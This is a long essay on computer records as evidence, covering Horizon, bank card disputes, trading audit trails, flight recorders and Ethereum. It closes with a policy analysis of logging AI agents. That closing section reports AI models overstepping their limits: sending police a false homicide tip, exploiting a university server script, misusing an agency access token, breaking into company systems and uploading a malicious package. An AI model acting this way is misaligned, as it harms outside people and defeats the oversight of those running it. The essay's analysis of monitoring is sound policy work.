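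The presumption makes sense for a clock or a pocket calculator, whose faults are usually obvious. Horizon processed so many transactions correctly that an occasional false shortfall looked more like dishonesty than a software error. Before chip cards, British banks had made a similar argument about phantom withdrawals.

### Remote access and the 2019 judgment

Horizon attached a user name to each entry, so an entry under a subpostmaster's name appeared to be her own. But Fujitsu's support staff could add, alter or delete data remotely, and in the first version of Horizon they could insert transactions that looked as if someone at the branch had made them. The Post Office insisted for years that nobody outside a branch could change its accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

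Fujitsu's support staff often made remote changes to correct faults, and nobody has shown that these changes caused most of the shortfalls. But once support staff could write entries that looked like a subpostmaster's, her user name no longer proved that she had made them. The Post Office would have needed a separate, trustworthy record of what the support staff did, but Fujitsu's records of their access were incomplete.

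A lawsuit by 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, revealed what had happened. Richard Roll, who had worked on Fujitsu's support team, testified about remote access. The Post Office resisted handing over the log of known errors, but the claimants' computer expert was able to study it, along with a very large number of internal fault reports. He and the Post Office's expert agreed that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that the first version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust".

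Courts began quashing convictions a year later. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *The Overturned Conviction Scheme* reports that 111 people sought compensation after courts had quashed their convictions. Reviewing cases one by one was slow, so in May 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland passed its own law soon afterwards.

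By 31 July 2026, about £1,666 million had gone to more than 13,300 claimants, according to the British government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). Most of the claimants had never been convicted. The largest scheme, described in the Post Office's *Horizon Shortfall Scheme*, is for current and former postmasters who believe earlier versions of Horizon caused them shortfalls. It had received 12,463 eligible claims when it closed to new applicants in January 2026, Asian Trader reports. These figures measure compensation, not the number of software errors, which nobody can now count.

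The presumption was still law after the convictions were overturned. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing it for criminal cases, in a consultation that closed that April. The ministry did not want to recreate the problems of the 1984 rule by requiring formal proof that every phone or breath-testing device worked, so it suggested treating software-generated evidence differently from evidence such as text messages or photographs.

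### How a log can report a PIN that nobody entered

Horizon's faults were mostly accidental, but criminals can also make a payment system produce a false record, and chip cards gave them a way to do it.

When a customer pays in a shop, the card may check the PIN and send the result to the shop's terminal. In 2010 researchers at Cambridge, including Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, showed that equipment placed between a stolen card and the terminal could send a false confirmation. The terminal then reported that the card had verified the PIN, although nobody had entered the right one. French investigators later found that criminals had used a version of this method to steal nearly €600,000. It did not work at cash machines, where the bank's own computers check the PIN.

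Murdoch and Anderson, in *Security Protocols and Evidence*, give other ways a bank's records can be wrong. A bank can log a payment as chip and PIN when the terminal had fallen back on the less secure magnetic stripe, or an employee can issue a duplicate card. They also describe how the banks' view of their own records influenced European law. Barclays told the EU in 2002 that its contracts made its records conclusive except for obvious errors. A 2005 draft directive stated that a record of a card's use "shall not, of itself, be sufficient" to prove that the customer had authorised a payment. The final version, in 2007, changed this to "not necessarily" sufficient, which let judges accept the record alone.

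Murdoch and Anderson propose five principles for systems whose records people may need in a dispute:

1. The operator should keep all the data and cryptographic keys needed to check a payment, and be able to disclose them.
2. Designers should test the procedures that police, lawyers and expert witnesses will use, as well as the payment system itself.
3. The parts of the system that produce the evidence should have a published design.
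4. An attack that defeats the payment system should not also defeat the evidence.
5. Independent experts appointed by the regulator should regularly review how banks investigate disputes, and should see reports of security breaches.

The fourth principle deals most directly with the false PIN record. If a thief has already passed the bank's checks, repeating them will only produce the same result. Murdoch and Anderson therefore suggest a separate log on the card, protected by its own keys, that investigators read only after a dispute. The bank would keep a copy in case the card was lost. The log would be good evidence of what the card had done, but even an accurate log of a correct PIN would not show who had typed it.

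### Two English judgments

English judges had a chance to test such records when two customers sued their banks. The first, Alain Job, disputed eight cash withdrawals, totalling £2,100, from February and March 2006. By the time his case against Halifax went to trial in 2009, his card and authentication code were gone. The bank's log indicated that the machines had read his chip, but a layman could not understand the printout, and the court relied on the bank's own specialist to interpret it.

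Murdoch, Job's expert witness, listed ways the log could be wrong, such as an error that produced two copies of the same card. Job's lawyer argued that the bank had to prove each step of the transactions, but the judge disagreed. There was no known history of successful attacks on chip withdrawals at cash machines, and the circumstances also counted against Job. He regularly used both machines, which were near his home, and the withdrawals stopped before he complained.

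The judge found only that the person who took the money was Job, someone Job had authorised, or someone who had got hold of the card and PIN through Job's gross negligence. These are very different accusations, and nobody could tell from the log which was true. The judge did not need to choose, because Job lost whichever was true.

The judge also warned that another court might hold it against a bank if it deleted data as Halifax had, which erased detailed records after 180 days even though Job had already disputed the withdrawals. He accepted that courts should not assume that a computer is working properly. But Job still had to pay more than £15,000 towards the bank's costs, which would discourage most people from suing over £2,100.

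The second customer, a London bus driver named Rahman, lost £23,915.76 in November 2008. A fraudster posing as a Barclays employee had tricked him into handing his card to a courier. Someone then phoned the bank, moved £20,400 from Rahman's savings into his current account, and spent £14,420 on a Rolex. Barclays could show that the buyer had used the genuine card and entered the right PIN on the first try.

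Barclays had a much weaker record of the transfer. It knew that the instruction had come by telephone, but not whether the caller had spoken to an employee or used the keypad, or which security questions he had answered. The trial judge nevertheless inferred in 2012 that Rahman had given the fraudster the information he needed. An appeal judge upheld this finding in 2013, partly because Rahman had lied about how he lost the card.

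Rahman's lies made the inference reasonable, but the result rewarded poor record-keeping. Everyone agreed that he had not made the transfer himself, so the question was whether his carelessness had enabled a thief to make it. The bank won most of the case without showing what the thief had said. If banks can win that way, they have little reason to keep better records of such calls.

### Independent copies, disclosure and error reports

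Supporters of compulsory records can reply that most of these failures came from bad records or from one side's control over them, and that better rules could correct both. Rahman's case partly supports them. The courier company's computer showed a collection from his address, although he denied that a courier had come to his home. Barclays had no record that he had called to report the fraud, but his telephone bill showed a call of almost 39 minutes to its lost-card line late on 14 November. The judge accepted the telephone bill as evidence and ordered Barclays to repay £6,230.28 for payments made after the call.

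The courier company and the telephone company had nothing to gain from the outcome, and neither had kept its record with this dispute in mind. Independent records would have helped subpostmasters too. If an outside organisation had received each branch's transactions as they happened, anyone could have compared its copy with Fujitsu's and found later changes. But the copy would have repeated any error the system made before sending the data. An independent archive of the £8,000 delivery would also have shown four deliveries, and someone would still have had to check them against the cash the Post Office had sent out.

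Disclosing known errors would help with faults of that kind. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed a compromise between the 1984 rule and the presumption. An organisation relying on its computer's records would first disclose its known faults, its security reviews and how it managed software changes. If these documents revealed a serious problem, or the organisation could not produce them, it would have to prove that the records in the case were reliable. Well-run organisations should already have most of these documents, so the extra work would fall mainly on organisations that lacked them or had serious problems to account for.

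Such a rule would have made the Horizon prosecutions much harder. It would work less well against faults that the operator had not noticed or had chosen not to record, so Murdoch and Anderson want outside experts to see breach reports too. People also need the means to use what an organisation discloses. Misra asked for more information about Horizon in 2010, but she did not get it and went to prison. The subpostmasters later succeeded after hundreds of them joined together and outside investors paid for the case.

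Better records would also leave some questions unanswered. A recording of the call to Barclays would have shown whether the thief answered the security questions correctly, but probably not whether he had learned the answers from Rahman, from someone else or from the card itself.

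## What made the gaps close, and how long it took

A common explanation for slow regulation is that governments act only after a disaster. In *When Will AI Agents Get Their Wagner Act?*, Shreves argues that new kinds of economic actor tend to operate without adequate rules for a generation or more, until something goes badly wrong. His clearest example is organised labour in the United States, where almost fifty years passed between the founding of the American Federation of Labor in 1886 and the Wagner Act of 1935, which protected collective bargaining.

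Stock trading roughly fits this pattern, but Congress passed the payments and credit laws within a few years and without any single disaster prompting them.

### Measuring the delays

The length of a delay depends on its starting date. In the table below, a technology is in "wide use" once several large firms run it as part of their normal business rather than as a trial.

By this definition, automated trading was in wide use by 1987 at the latest. That year large investors were using program trading, in which computers help send orders for a whole list of shares at once. In 1988 GAO, the audit agency of Congress, compared how three official inquiries had judged program trading's effect on the October 1987 crash. American banks had about 2,000 cash machines by 1973. The date for credit scoring is the roughest, but finance companies, large retailers and some card issuers were using scorecards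 by about 1970.

| | Trading | Payments | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide use | 1987 | 1973 | About 1970 |
| Trigger | Flash Crash, 2010 | A commission's study, 1974–77 | Campaigns against discrimination, early 1970s |
| Binding rule | July 2012 | November 1978 | March 1976 |
| Working system | July 2024 | May 1980 | March 1977 |
| Years from wide use to rule | 25 | 5 | 6 |
| Years from rule to working system | 12 | 2 | 1 |
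| Total years | 37 | 7 | 7 |

Every delay is longer if counted from the first commercial use. The New York Stock Exchange began routing orders electronically in 1976, the first American cash machine opened in 1969, and Fair and Isaac sold their first scoring system in 1958. That makes the delays 48 years for trading, 11 for payments and 19 for credit.

If wide use instead means that the technology handles most of the activity, the delays shrink or disappear. High-frequency traders took part in more than half of US share trading by about 2009, three years before the CAT rule and 15 years before the database was finished. Most American households did not yet use cash machines in 1978, and credit bureaus did not sell general-purpose scores until 1989, so by this definition the payments and credit laws came before wide use. Trading is the slowest case under all three definitions, but whether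 the law lagged behind the technology in payments and credit depends on the definition.

The end dates are not quite comparable either. The payments and credit laws took effect on a fixed day, whether or not firms complied. Citibank, for example, could not prove in Ognibene's case, which arose in 1981, that it had given him the required disclosures. The CAT had to be built, and it was useful before it was complete. According to a 2024 article on its completion by the financial news site Sherwood News, SEC staff used the database to find suspicious trades by Lawrence Billimek, an employee of a large fund manager, and a retired friend in the business. Billimek had tipped off his friend about the fund's coming orders, and the pair made about $47 million over six years. Prosecutors charged them in December 2022, a year and a half before the database was finished.

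### Where the fourteen years went

The exchanges reported that the CAT was complete 14 years and ten weeks after the Flash Crash. Sherwood News gives a period about six weeks shorter because it counts to 31 May 2024, the deadline for brokers to report customer information. In February 2025, the SEC dropped most of the customer information requirement for individual Americans.

The SEC took 26 of the 170 months to propose and adopt its rule. Another 52 months passed before it approved the exchanges' plan, and building the system took the remaining 92. According to the timeline in the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), the exchanges submitted a plan in September 2014 and replaced it five months later. In January 2017 they chose Thesys Technologies to build the database, and two years later they voted to give the job to FINRA.

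Critics blame the SEC for leaving the design to the industry. Sherwood News reports that the exchanges and brokers had a reason to work slowly because they expected to pay for the CAT. It also reports that some observers thought the CAT threatened FINRA's standing, because it would replace the audit trail FINRA ran. The work was also hard because thousands of firms had to synchronise their clocks and agree on how precisely to record the time.

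The SEC built a simpler tool much faster. By 2013 its MIDAS system took in a billion records a day from the exchanges' own data feeds, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. These feeds already existed, so the SEC did not have to wait for firms to agree on anything new. However, the feeds did not identify customers, so MIDAS could help the SEC explain a crash but not find out who was behind a series of orders.

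### Crashes that did not produce records

The crash of October 1987 was far worse than the one in 2010. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 23% in a day and did not recover within minutes. President Reagan appointed a task force under former senator Nicholas Brady, which reported within 60 days (Reagan Library, 1988). It concluded that shares, options and futures were really one market. Two months later the exchanges were still making decisions without considering how they affected related markets, according to WatersTechnology's *Exchanges Ignore Brady Plea For Intermarket Coordination*.

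The crash led to market-wide trading halts in 1988, but better records took much longer. According to the SEC (1994), Congress found that the agency could not properly analyse the falls of 1987 and 1989 because it lacked specific authority to collect broad data on investors' trades. In 1990 Congress gave the SEC the power to make large traders identify themselves. Akin Gump's *SEC Adopts Large Trader Reporting Regime* notes that the SEC proposed rules in 1991 and again in 1994 but adopted neither.

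The SEC tried again with *Large Trader Reporting System*, published on 23 April 2010, thirteen days before the Flash Crash. This time it adopted the rule, in July 2011, almost 24 years after the 1987 crash. The rule requires anyone who trades at least two million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month, to register and give brokers an identification number.

A crisis was therefore not enough to close this gap. The proposal came before the Flash Crash, so the crash cannot have prompted it, but it probably helped the proposal succeed. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Rule Requiring Large Trader Reporting* says the crash "intensified the spotlight" on the SEC's ability to analyse market events. Two similar proposals had failed in calmer years. That comparison is weak evidence at best, because trading had also become much faster since 1994 and different people ran the SEC.

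### Rules that came without a crash

The older trading records, by contrast, came out of a misconduct case. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many popular Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. Their research helped set off investigations that ended in the 1996 settlement, and firms began reporting to the new audit trail in 1999. Regulators got this record in about five years because they had found misconduct and could make better records part of the settlement.

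Congress set up a commission on electronic payments while the technology was still spreading. It passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act four years after creating the commission, even though late appointments had delayed the commission's work by more than a year. Congress also had a model in its 1970 law that limited a customer's liability for a stolen credit card to $50.

Congress passed the credit law after women's groups pressed for it. In 1972 women told another national commission, on consumer finance, that lenders had refused them credit in their own names or ignored a wife's income when a couple applied for a mortgage. Much of the discrimination they described came from human loan officers following company policy, but the duty to give reasons also covered scorecards. Applicants gained a right to question automated decisions largely as a side effect of a law meant to stop discrimination.

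Shreves could answer that years of unfair refusals were a crisis for the women refused. But almost every law responds to somebody's complaint, and if any widespread complaint counts as a crisis, no historical case could disprove the claim that rules follow crises.

### Who paid and who resisted

Building the CAT cost more than $700 million, according to Sherwood News. The exchanges paid the early bills, and a fee notice in the Federal Register (2024) describes charges meant to recover part of this money from brokers. Citadel and the American Securities Association had already sued, arguing that brokers were unfairly paying for everything and that the SEC had no authority to create the CAT.

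The appeals court rejected the funding scheme in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers (FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). Under the temporary scheme that replaced it, the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the charge on a trade.

The payments law required banks to pay for receipts, investigations and refunds, and the credit law required lenders to work out and mail the reasons for their decisions. Banks and lenders presumably passed much of the cost on to customers. Cost was an objection there too, but each bank or lender could comply without waiting for a rival.

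The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) required competing exchanges to agree on a single design, jointly hire a builder and split the cost. This need to coordinate probably explains the delays better than the scale of the event that prompted each reform, since the case with the most dramatic event took the longest.

### Flight recorders

The SEC Historical Society reports that after the Flash Crash, Senator Ted Kaufman complained that "We don't have a black box on our markets". Aviation's black boxes also arrived slowly, despite the industry's reputation for learning from every crash.

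A series of airline crashes in the early 1940s led the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American air safety, to require a recording device. The first rule, in 1941, required it to record only altitude and whether the radio was transmitting, according to Australian Aviation's *The Role of Flight Recorders*. According to Grossi's *Aviation Recorder Overview* (2006), wartime shortages held up development, and the Board extended its deadline three times before withdrawing the rule in 1944. The Board issued another rule in 1947 and withdrew it a year later because nobody could supply a suitable recorder.

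By November 1955 the Civil Aeronautics Board had heard that a reliable flight recorder existed, and it proposed a third rule. According to the Board's *Flight Recorders* (1957), supporters thought recorders might have been of some value in about a quarter of the accidents it had studied. Opponents thought the share was very small, and estimated that recorders would cost the scheduled airlines about $9 million over five years. They also cited the two failed rules as evidence that the equipment was unreliable.

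The Board agreed that recorders cost too much to require on the whole fleet. It required them only on large aircraft certified to fly above 25,000 feet, which exempted older planes that flew lower. It chose the high-flying aircraft because the industry had little experience of flying at those heights and speeds. These planes were also expensive and carried more passengers, so a recorder would add relatively little to their cost. The deadline was July 1958, and the first American jet airliner entered service that October, so recorders were compulsory on jets before jets were in wide use.

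The crashes of the 1940s created demand for flight recorders, but most of the 17-year delay came from the lack of a working device. Once one was available, the Board acted in less than three years. The early recorders were still poor. They scratched lines on metal foil that moved about six inches an hour, so a whole accident might take up a tenth of an inch. Airlines often mounted them near the cockpit or in the wheel well, where fire and impact destroyed the foil.

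Voice recorders followed in 1966 and 1967. Some pilots objected to having their conversations recorded. In Australia, where the scientist David Warren had built an early voice recorder in the 1950s, the pilots' union treated the idea as spying.

Several protections made recording easier to accept. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, investigators take both recorders to the board's headquarters after an accident. Unlike Halifax in Job's case, the airline does not get to interpret its own record. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been fully independent of the transport department since 1975, and it cannot fine anyone. Federal law stops it from publishing cockpit recordings, limits their use in lawsuits and keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of claims for damages.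 The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, may not use voice recordings to penalise them.

These limits may make it harder for bereaved families to use the recordings in court. But pilots have less reason to resist a recorder when its main purpose is to prevent accidents.

Airlines had their own reasons to accept recorders. Grossi writes that the industry realised in the 1940s that it could prosper only if the public trusted it to find the causes of accidents quickly. A crash at one airline can frighten passengers away from all of them, and a rule that covers every airline stops any of them from saving money by going without recorders. Recorders also help with maintenance. From the 1970s airlines used optional "quick access" recorders, which were easy to download and usually stored far more measurements than the compulsory ones, but were not built to survive a crash.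 An operator may therefore keep excellent records for its own purposes that investigators cannot recover after an accident.

Independent investigators could not make the FAA improve the flight recorders it required. For 30 years the NTSB and its predecessor asked for upgrades, and the FAA repeatedly refused, mainly because of the cost. It changed the rules in 1987 and 1988, after several prominent accidents. In 1998 the recorders on a Swissair jet stopped nearly six minutes before it hit the sea off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. Investigators made recommendations in March 1999. The FAA agreed to them within days and promised a proposal by the end of that summer, but did not publish one until February 2005.

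Voice recorders also have a simpler weakness. They record over their oldest sound, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that this erases evidence in less serious incidents, when the power stays on. European regulators required longer recordings on new large airliners from 2021. Congress required 25 hours in May 2024, four months after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight and the jet's two-hour recorder erased the sound of the event. The NTSB has also long wanted cameras in cockpits. In *Install Crash-Resistant Recorders and Establish Flight Data Monitoring Programs*, it complains that the FAA, citing privacy, security and cost, has not required them.

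In aviation, then, accidents seem to have mattered most when a regulator already knew what to require and was refusing to impose the cost.

### The cases that nobody remembers

Trading, payments, credit and aviation have well-documented histories because people eventually acted to close their gaps. A technology whose gap never closed has no founding statute or anniversary, so it is easy to leave out. Leaving out such cases makes the delays look shorter than they are. If ten technologies created gaps, and three closed within ten years while seven remain open, we could not use the average of the three to estimate how long the other seven will last.

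Congress passed the payments law without a disaster, and the 1987 crash was not enough to close the gap in trading, so a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient to close a gap. But there are too few cases to tell how often gaps close, how long they typically last or whether commissions work better than crises. The cases also aren't fully independent. Congress passed the payments and credit laws in the same decade, along with many other consumer protections, so the politics of the 1970s may explain their speed better than anything about cash machines or scorecards.

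Blockchains, by contrast, began with the record that regulators of other systems spent years trying to get. A blockchain is a shared ledger of transactions that many computers store and check. On Ethereum, one of the largest, people can also store programs that hold money and pay it out automatically. Anyone can read the programs and see every payment.

In 2016 thousands of people put about $150 million of ether, Ethereum's currency, into The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program sent money out before it updated the recipient's balance. That June an attacker exploited this with a second program that requested another payment each time it received one, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $60 million. Anyone could see what had happened and why, but not who had done it. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued in an anonymous letter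 that the program's code was the contract and that the code had allowed the withdrawals.

Ethereum's users, rather than a court or regulator, returned the money. The program's rules prevented the attacker from spending it for several weeks, and in July most users adopted new software that moved it to an account from which investors could reclaim it. A minority objected to changing the outcome and kept the old version running as a separate currency. A year later, the SEC published a report concluding that The DAO had sold securities, but it brought no charges.

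The next large failure ended differently. In November 2017 a user took control of a shared program on which hundreds of digital wallets depended, apparently by accident, and then deleted it, which locked up more than 500,000 ether, worth about $150 million. The record was again complete, and this time the cause was an openly reported mistake. Parity, the company that had written the wallets, supported a proposal to restore the program, but in a 2018 poll weighted by how much ether people held, about 55% of the vote was against it, and the money stayed locked.

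The DAO and Parity failures both involved faulty code, a public record and a technical way to recover the money. But The DAO held about 14% of all ether, so many of the people who could approve a rescue had their own money at stake. Far fewer had lost anything in the Parity wallets, and opponents feared that another rescue would encourage endless requests for more.

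## How far the comparison with AI agents holds

When Ethereum's programs failed, anyone could read the record. AI agents usually leave a detailed record too, but the company that runs them keeps it private, while their actions affect websites and people outside the company. Several incidents in 2026 showed how useful these private records are.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which described the murder and had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty, according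 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out sending forms. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October (8 October by Anthropic's own account). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

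The police and Anthropic had each held a record of the tip since July. After the warning, the police found the tip in their website's files, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Until then they had no reason to look for it and no sign that a machine had written it. Anthropic had a transcript, a log of what a model reads, writes and does during a task, but had not noticed what was in it. Once someone connected the two records, the instruction, the page, the words and the time were clear, but the model's reason for sending the tip was less clear. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, but says this view may change.

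Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the report that disclosed the tip, describes other cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions on real websites. One model could not reach a tool on a university's server, so it exploited a flaw in a script there to run its own commands. Another used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee.

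Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal, but outsiders can't check this. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred. Most affected organisations are also unnamed, partly at their own request. One exception is the link-shortening service da.gd, whose operator contacted Anthropic.

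### Searching 481 million transcripts

The tip was discovered during a wider search that began with more serious incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those and found the same four incidents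 and no others as severe.

Judged by the SEC's four qualities, these records were fairly complete but not timely. Each run in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so nobody could read even a small fraction of such logs unaided. Anthropic had to find seven runs among hundreds of millions, and relied on another AI model for most of the reading.

Outsiders sometimes noticed problems much sooner. In one of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests of the same model. In nine of the 43 test runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment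 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic has since added a check that works before the action. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This resembles a pre-trade control, but a broker's check compares an order with a fixed number, whereas Anthropic's has to recognise suspicious behaviour. It also protects only Anthropic's own tests, so other companies would have to build or buy their own.

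### The case for copying financial records

Savitt (2026), in *The Blueprint Already Exists*, argues that financial markets have already solved this problem, imperfectly, and that the match with AI agents is "exact". When computers began choosing where to send orders, brokers could no longer ask a trader to explain the choice. Regulators responded by making firms preserve the circumstances of each decision. Savitt proposes an equivalent for agents of four financial safeguards:

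- **Records of the decision.** Brokers must use reasonable diligence to get customers the best market for their orders, and they keep evidence of the prices and venues available. An agent would similarly record what it saw, its instructions, its alternatives and what it did.
- **Storage that nobody can quietly alter.** An SEC rule sets out how brokers must preserve their records. An agent's records would be equally secure and detailed enough for someone to run the decision again.
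- **A gate before the action.** A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller in a trade. For an agent, a gate would block any action for which no valid human authorisation was on file.
- **Surveillance.** Market regulators look for trading patterns that suggest manipulation. Companies would likewise watch for agents that depart from their normal behaviour.

Savitt's best point is that the record should date from the moment of the decision, because someone who writes an explanation after a loss can fit it to the outcome. He also distinguishes a good decision from a bad one that happened to work out, and the result alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

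But the financial record is less complete than he suggests. The Consolidated Audit Trail records who sent which order and when, but not why. Most of the evidence about a broker's choices is in the broker's own files, and regulators must ask for it. A broker can at least list the venues it did not choose, since there are only dozens, whereas no one could list all the emails that an agent decided not to write.

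The clearing house comparison leaves out a clearing house's most useful function, which is to guarantee trades. A clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and it completes the trade if one side defaults. Savitt's gate would check whether an action was permitted, but it would not pay anyone if the permitted action caused harm.

The gate might not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, either. A gate that blocked every action without explicit permission would have blocked the form if nobody had approved sending forms. But the model's task was to try things on web pages, so its supervisors could easily have approved forms in general, and the gate would then have let the tip through as authorised. To block the tip even then, the gate would have to distinguish a police form from a newsletter sign-up.

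Savitt argues that whoever builds this infrastructure first will have a commercial advantage for ten to twenty years, and he invites interested readers to contact him. He therefore has reason to present the financial model as a finished design, though that doesn't make his proposal wrong.

### Where agents differ from trading programs

In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the blogger meelod also starts from finance but calls it "a discipline of questions" rather than a template. A trading program sends and cancels orders, reads prices and manages positions, and anyone can tell whether it stayed within its limits. An agent can write code, contact people and combine tools in ways its designers did not foresee, and it can change overnight when a supplier updates the model. In meelod's view, the useful questions are what a system can do, who owns its limits, what it logs and who can stop it.

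The table compares American share trading, after decades of regulation, with AI agents in late 2026.

| Feature | Share trading | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Mostly placing, changing, cancelling and filling orders | Almost anything a person can do through software |
| Participants | Registered brokers and exchanges | Anyone with access to a model |
| Format and clocks | One reporting specification and a set clock tolerance | Each company's own logs, with some voluntary standards |
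| Regulator | The SEC | None for agents as a whole |
| Repeatable behaviour | Usually the same order from the same inputs | Often different actions from the same inputs |
| Chains of firms | Every firm reports keys that link an order's steps | No general duty to pass on a key |

The lack of registration is probably the most serious difference. The SEC could compel thousands of firms to report because they needed its permission to do business. People can download many capable models and run agents on their own computers, so a reporting duty would reach the large providers and miss the people with the most to hide. Such a duty could still be worthwhile, since a few providers supply a large share of the models that agents use.

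Precise clocks matter less for AI agents than for trading. An agent typically takes seconds over each step, so the ordinary clocks on internet servers are usually accurate enough to put its actions in order. A common record format is harder to define, because it might have to describe a medical form, a line of code or a hotel booking, whereas a share order needs only a few dozen standard fields.

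Agents' behaviour is more repeatable than it looks. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times, at the setting that should always give the same answer, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server processes requests in groups whose size depends on how busy it is, and the group size slightly changes the arithmetic. After the researchers rewrote parts of the software, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly. Companies could therefore reproduce an agent's decision if they kept the model, its settings and everything it had read.

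Researchers can also rerun an agent with one thing changed, which nobody could do with the market of 6 May 2010. Anthropic did this in its September assessment. An unreleased model had stopped attacking a company when it identified the company as real, which looked like good judgment. When researchers restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns. The original record was accurate, but it made the model seem safer than it was. The reruns also had limits, because another model had to simulate the outside systems.

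Chains of AI agents recreate the problem that regulators had with brokers. Suppose a customer asks one company's AI travel agent for a refundable room. It passes the request to a hotel's agent, which asks a third company's agent to charge her card. The room turns out to be nonrefundable. The first agent's log includes the word "refundable", the second shows a request without it, and the third shows a valid charge. All three logs could be accurate. A shared reference would let an investigator compare the messages and see where the word disappeared. Without one, the customer would have to persuade three companies to search their files, and two of them might not know who she is.

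The technical part of tracing requests between programs is largely solved. A web standard called Trace Context lets programs pass along a reference number with each request, and companies use it to follow requests through their own systems. When a request passes from one company to another, either company can discard the number or start a new one, because it may not trust the other's number or may not want to reveal its own.

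### What a usable agent record would contain

Savitt's basic entry has a timestamp, a coded fingerprint of what the agent read, the version of its instructions, the action it took and a pointer to the result. For agents that act on other people's systems, the entry should also identify the model version, the organisation running the agent, the person the agent was acting for and any other agent that sent the request. It should include the exact tool call, which is the model's command to a piece of software such as a web browser. An agent's summary of what it did is a poor substitute because the summary may be wrong.

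The table applies this to the Philadelphia tip. The events are real, but the reference numbers are invented. The entries show what a good record would contain, which may differ from what Anthropic or the police kept.

| Step | What the record should hold | Who holds it | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The task, the forbidden actions and who set them | Anthropic | Run 52 |
| Page read | A copy of the murder page as the model received it | Anthropic | Run 52, action 1 |
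| Permission | The version of the rules, which did not forbid forms | Anthropic | Run 52, action 2 |
| Tool call | The text, the blank fields, the web address and the time | Anthropic | Run 52, action 2 |
| **The trace breaks here** | **Nothing connects run 52 with tip 3107** | **Nobody** | **None** |
| Receipt | The text and the time it arrived | Police website | Tip 3107 |
| Effect | The spam label and the fact that nobody forwarded the tip | Police website | Tip 3107 |

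Anthropic could give the police the date and wording of the tip, and the police could search for a match. The police could not have begun the search themselves, because the tip was anonymous and they didn't know which company to ask. A person harmed by an agent usually won't know which company to ask either.

Two small additions would repair the break. The agent would attach a reference to its request, and the website would return a receipt number for the operator to store. Payment companies are already building similar links into agents' purchases, and they can require these links because merchants want to be paid. But a police department that invites anonymous tips has good reason not to make senders identify themselves.

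### Agent identifiers and what companies disclose

Researchers proposed such links before the incidents of 2026. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examined identifiers that show when an agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and logs of agents' activity. An identifier could tell a website which system it was dealing with and whom to contact if something went wrong. For agents that people run themselves, the paper considers getting information from the companies that supply computing power and online tools.

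South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, worked out how an agent could prove who had authorised it. They extended the systems people already use to log in to one website through an account at another. The agent would carry credentials identifying itself, the user and the permissions the user had given it. A website could then check, for example, that a particular person had authorised the agent to read her calendar but not change it.

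OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already digitally signs its web requests, so a site can confirm where they came from. Such signatures make identifiers hard to fake, but nothing requires agents to carry them.

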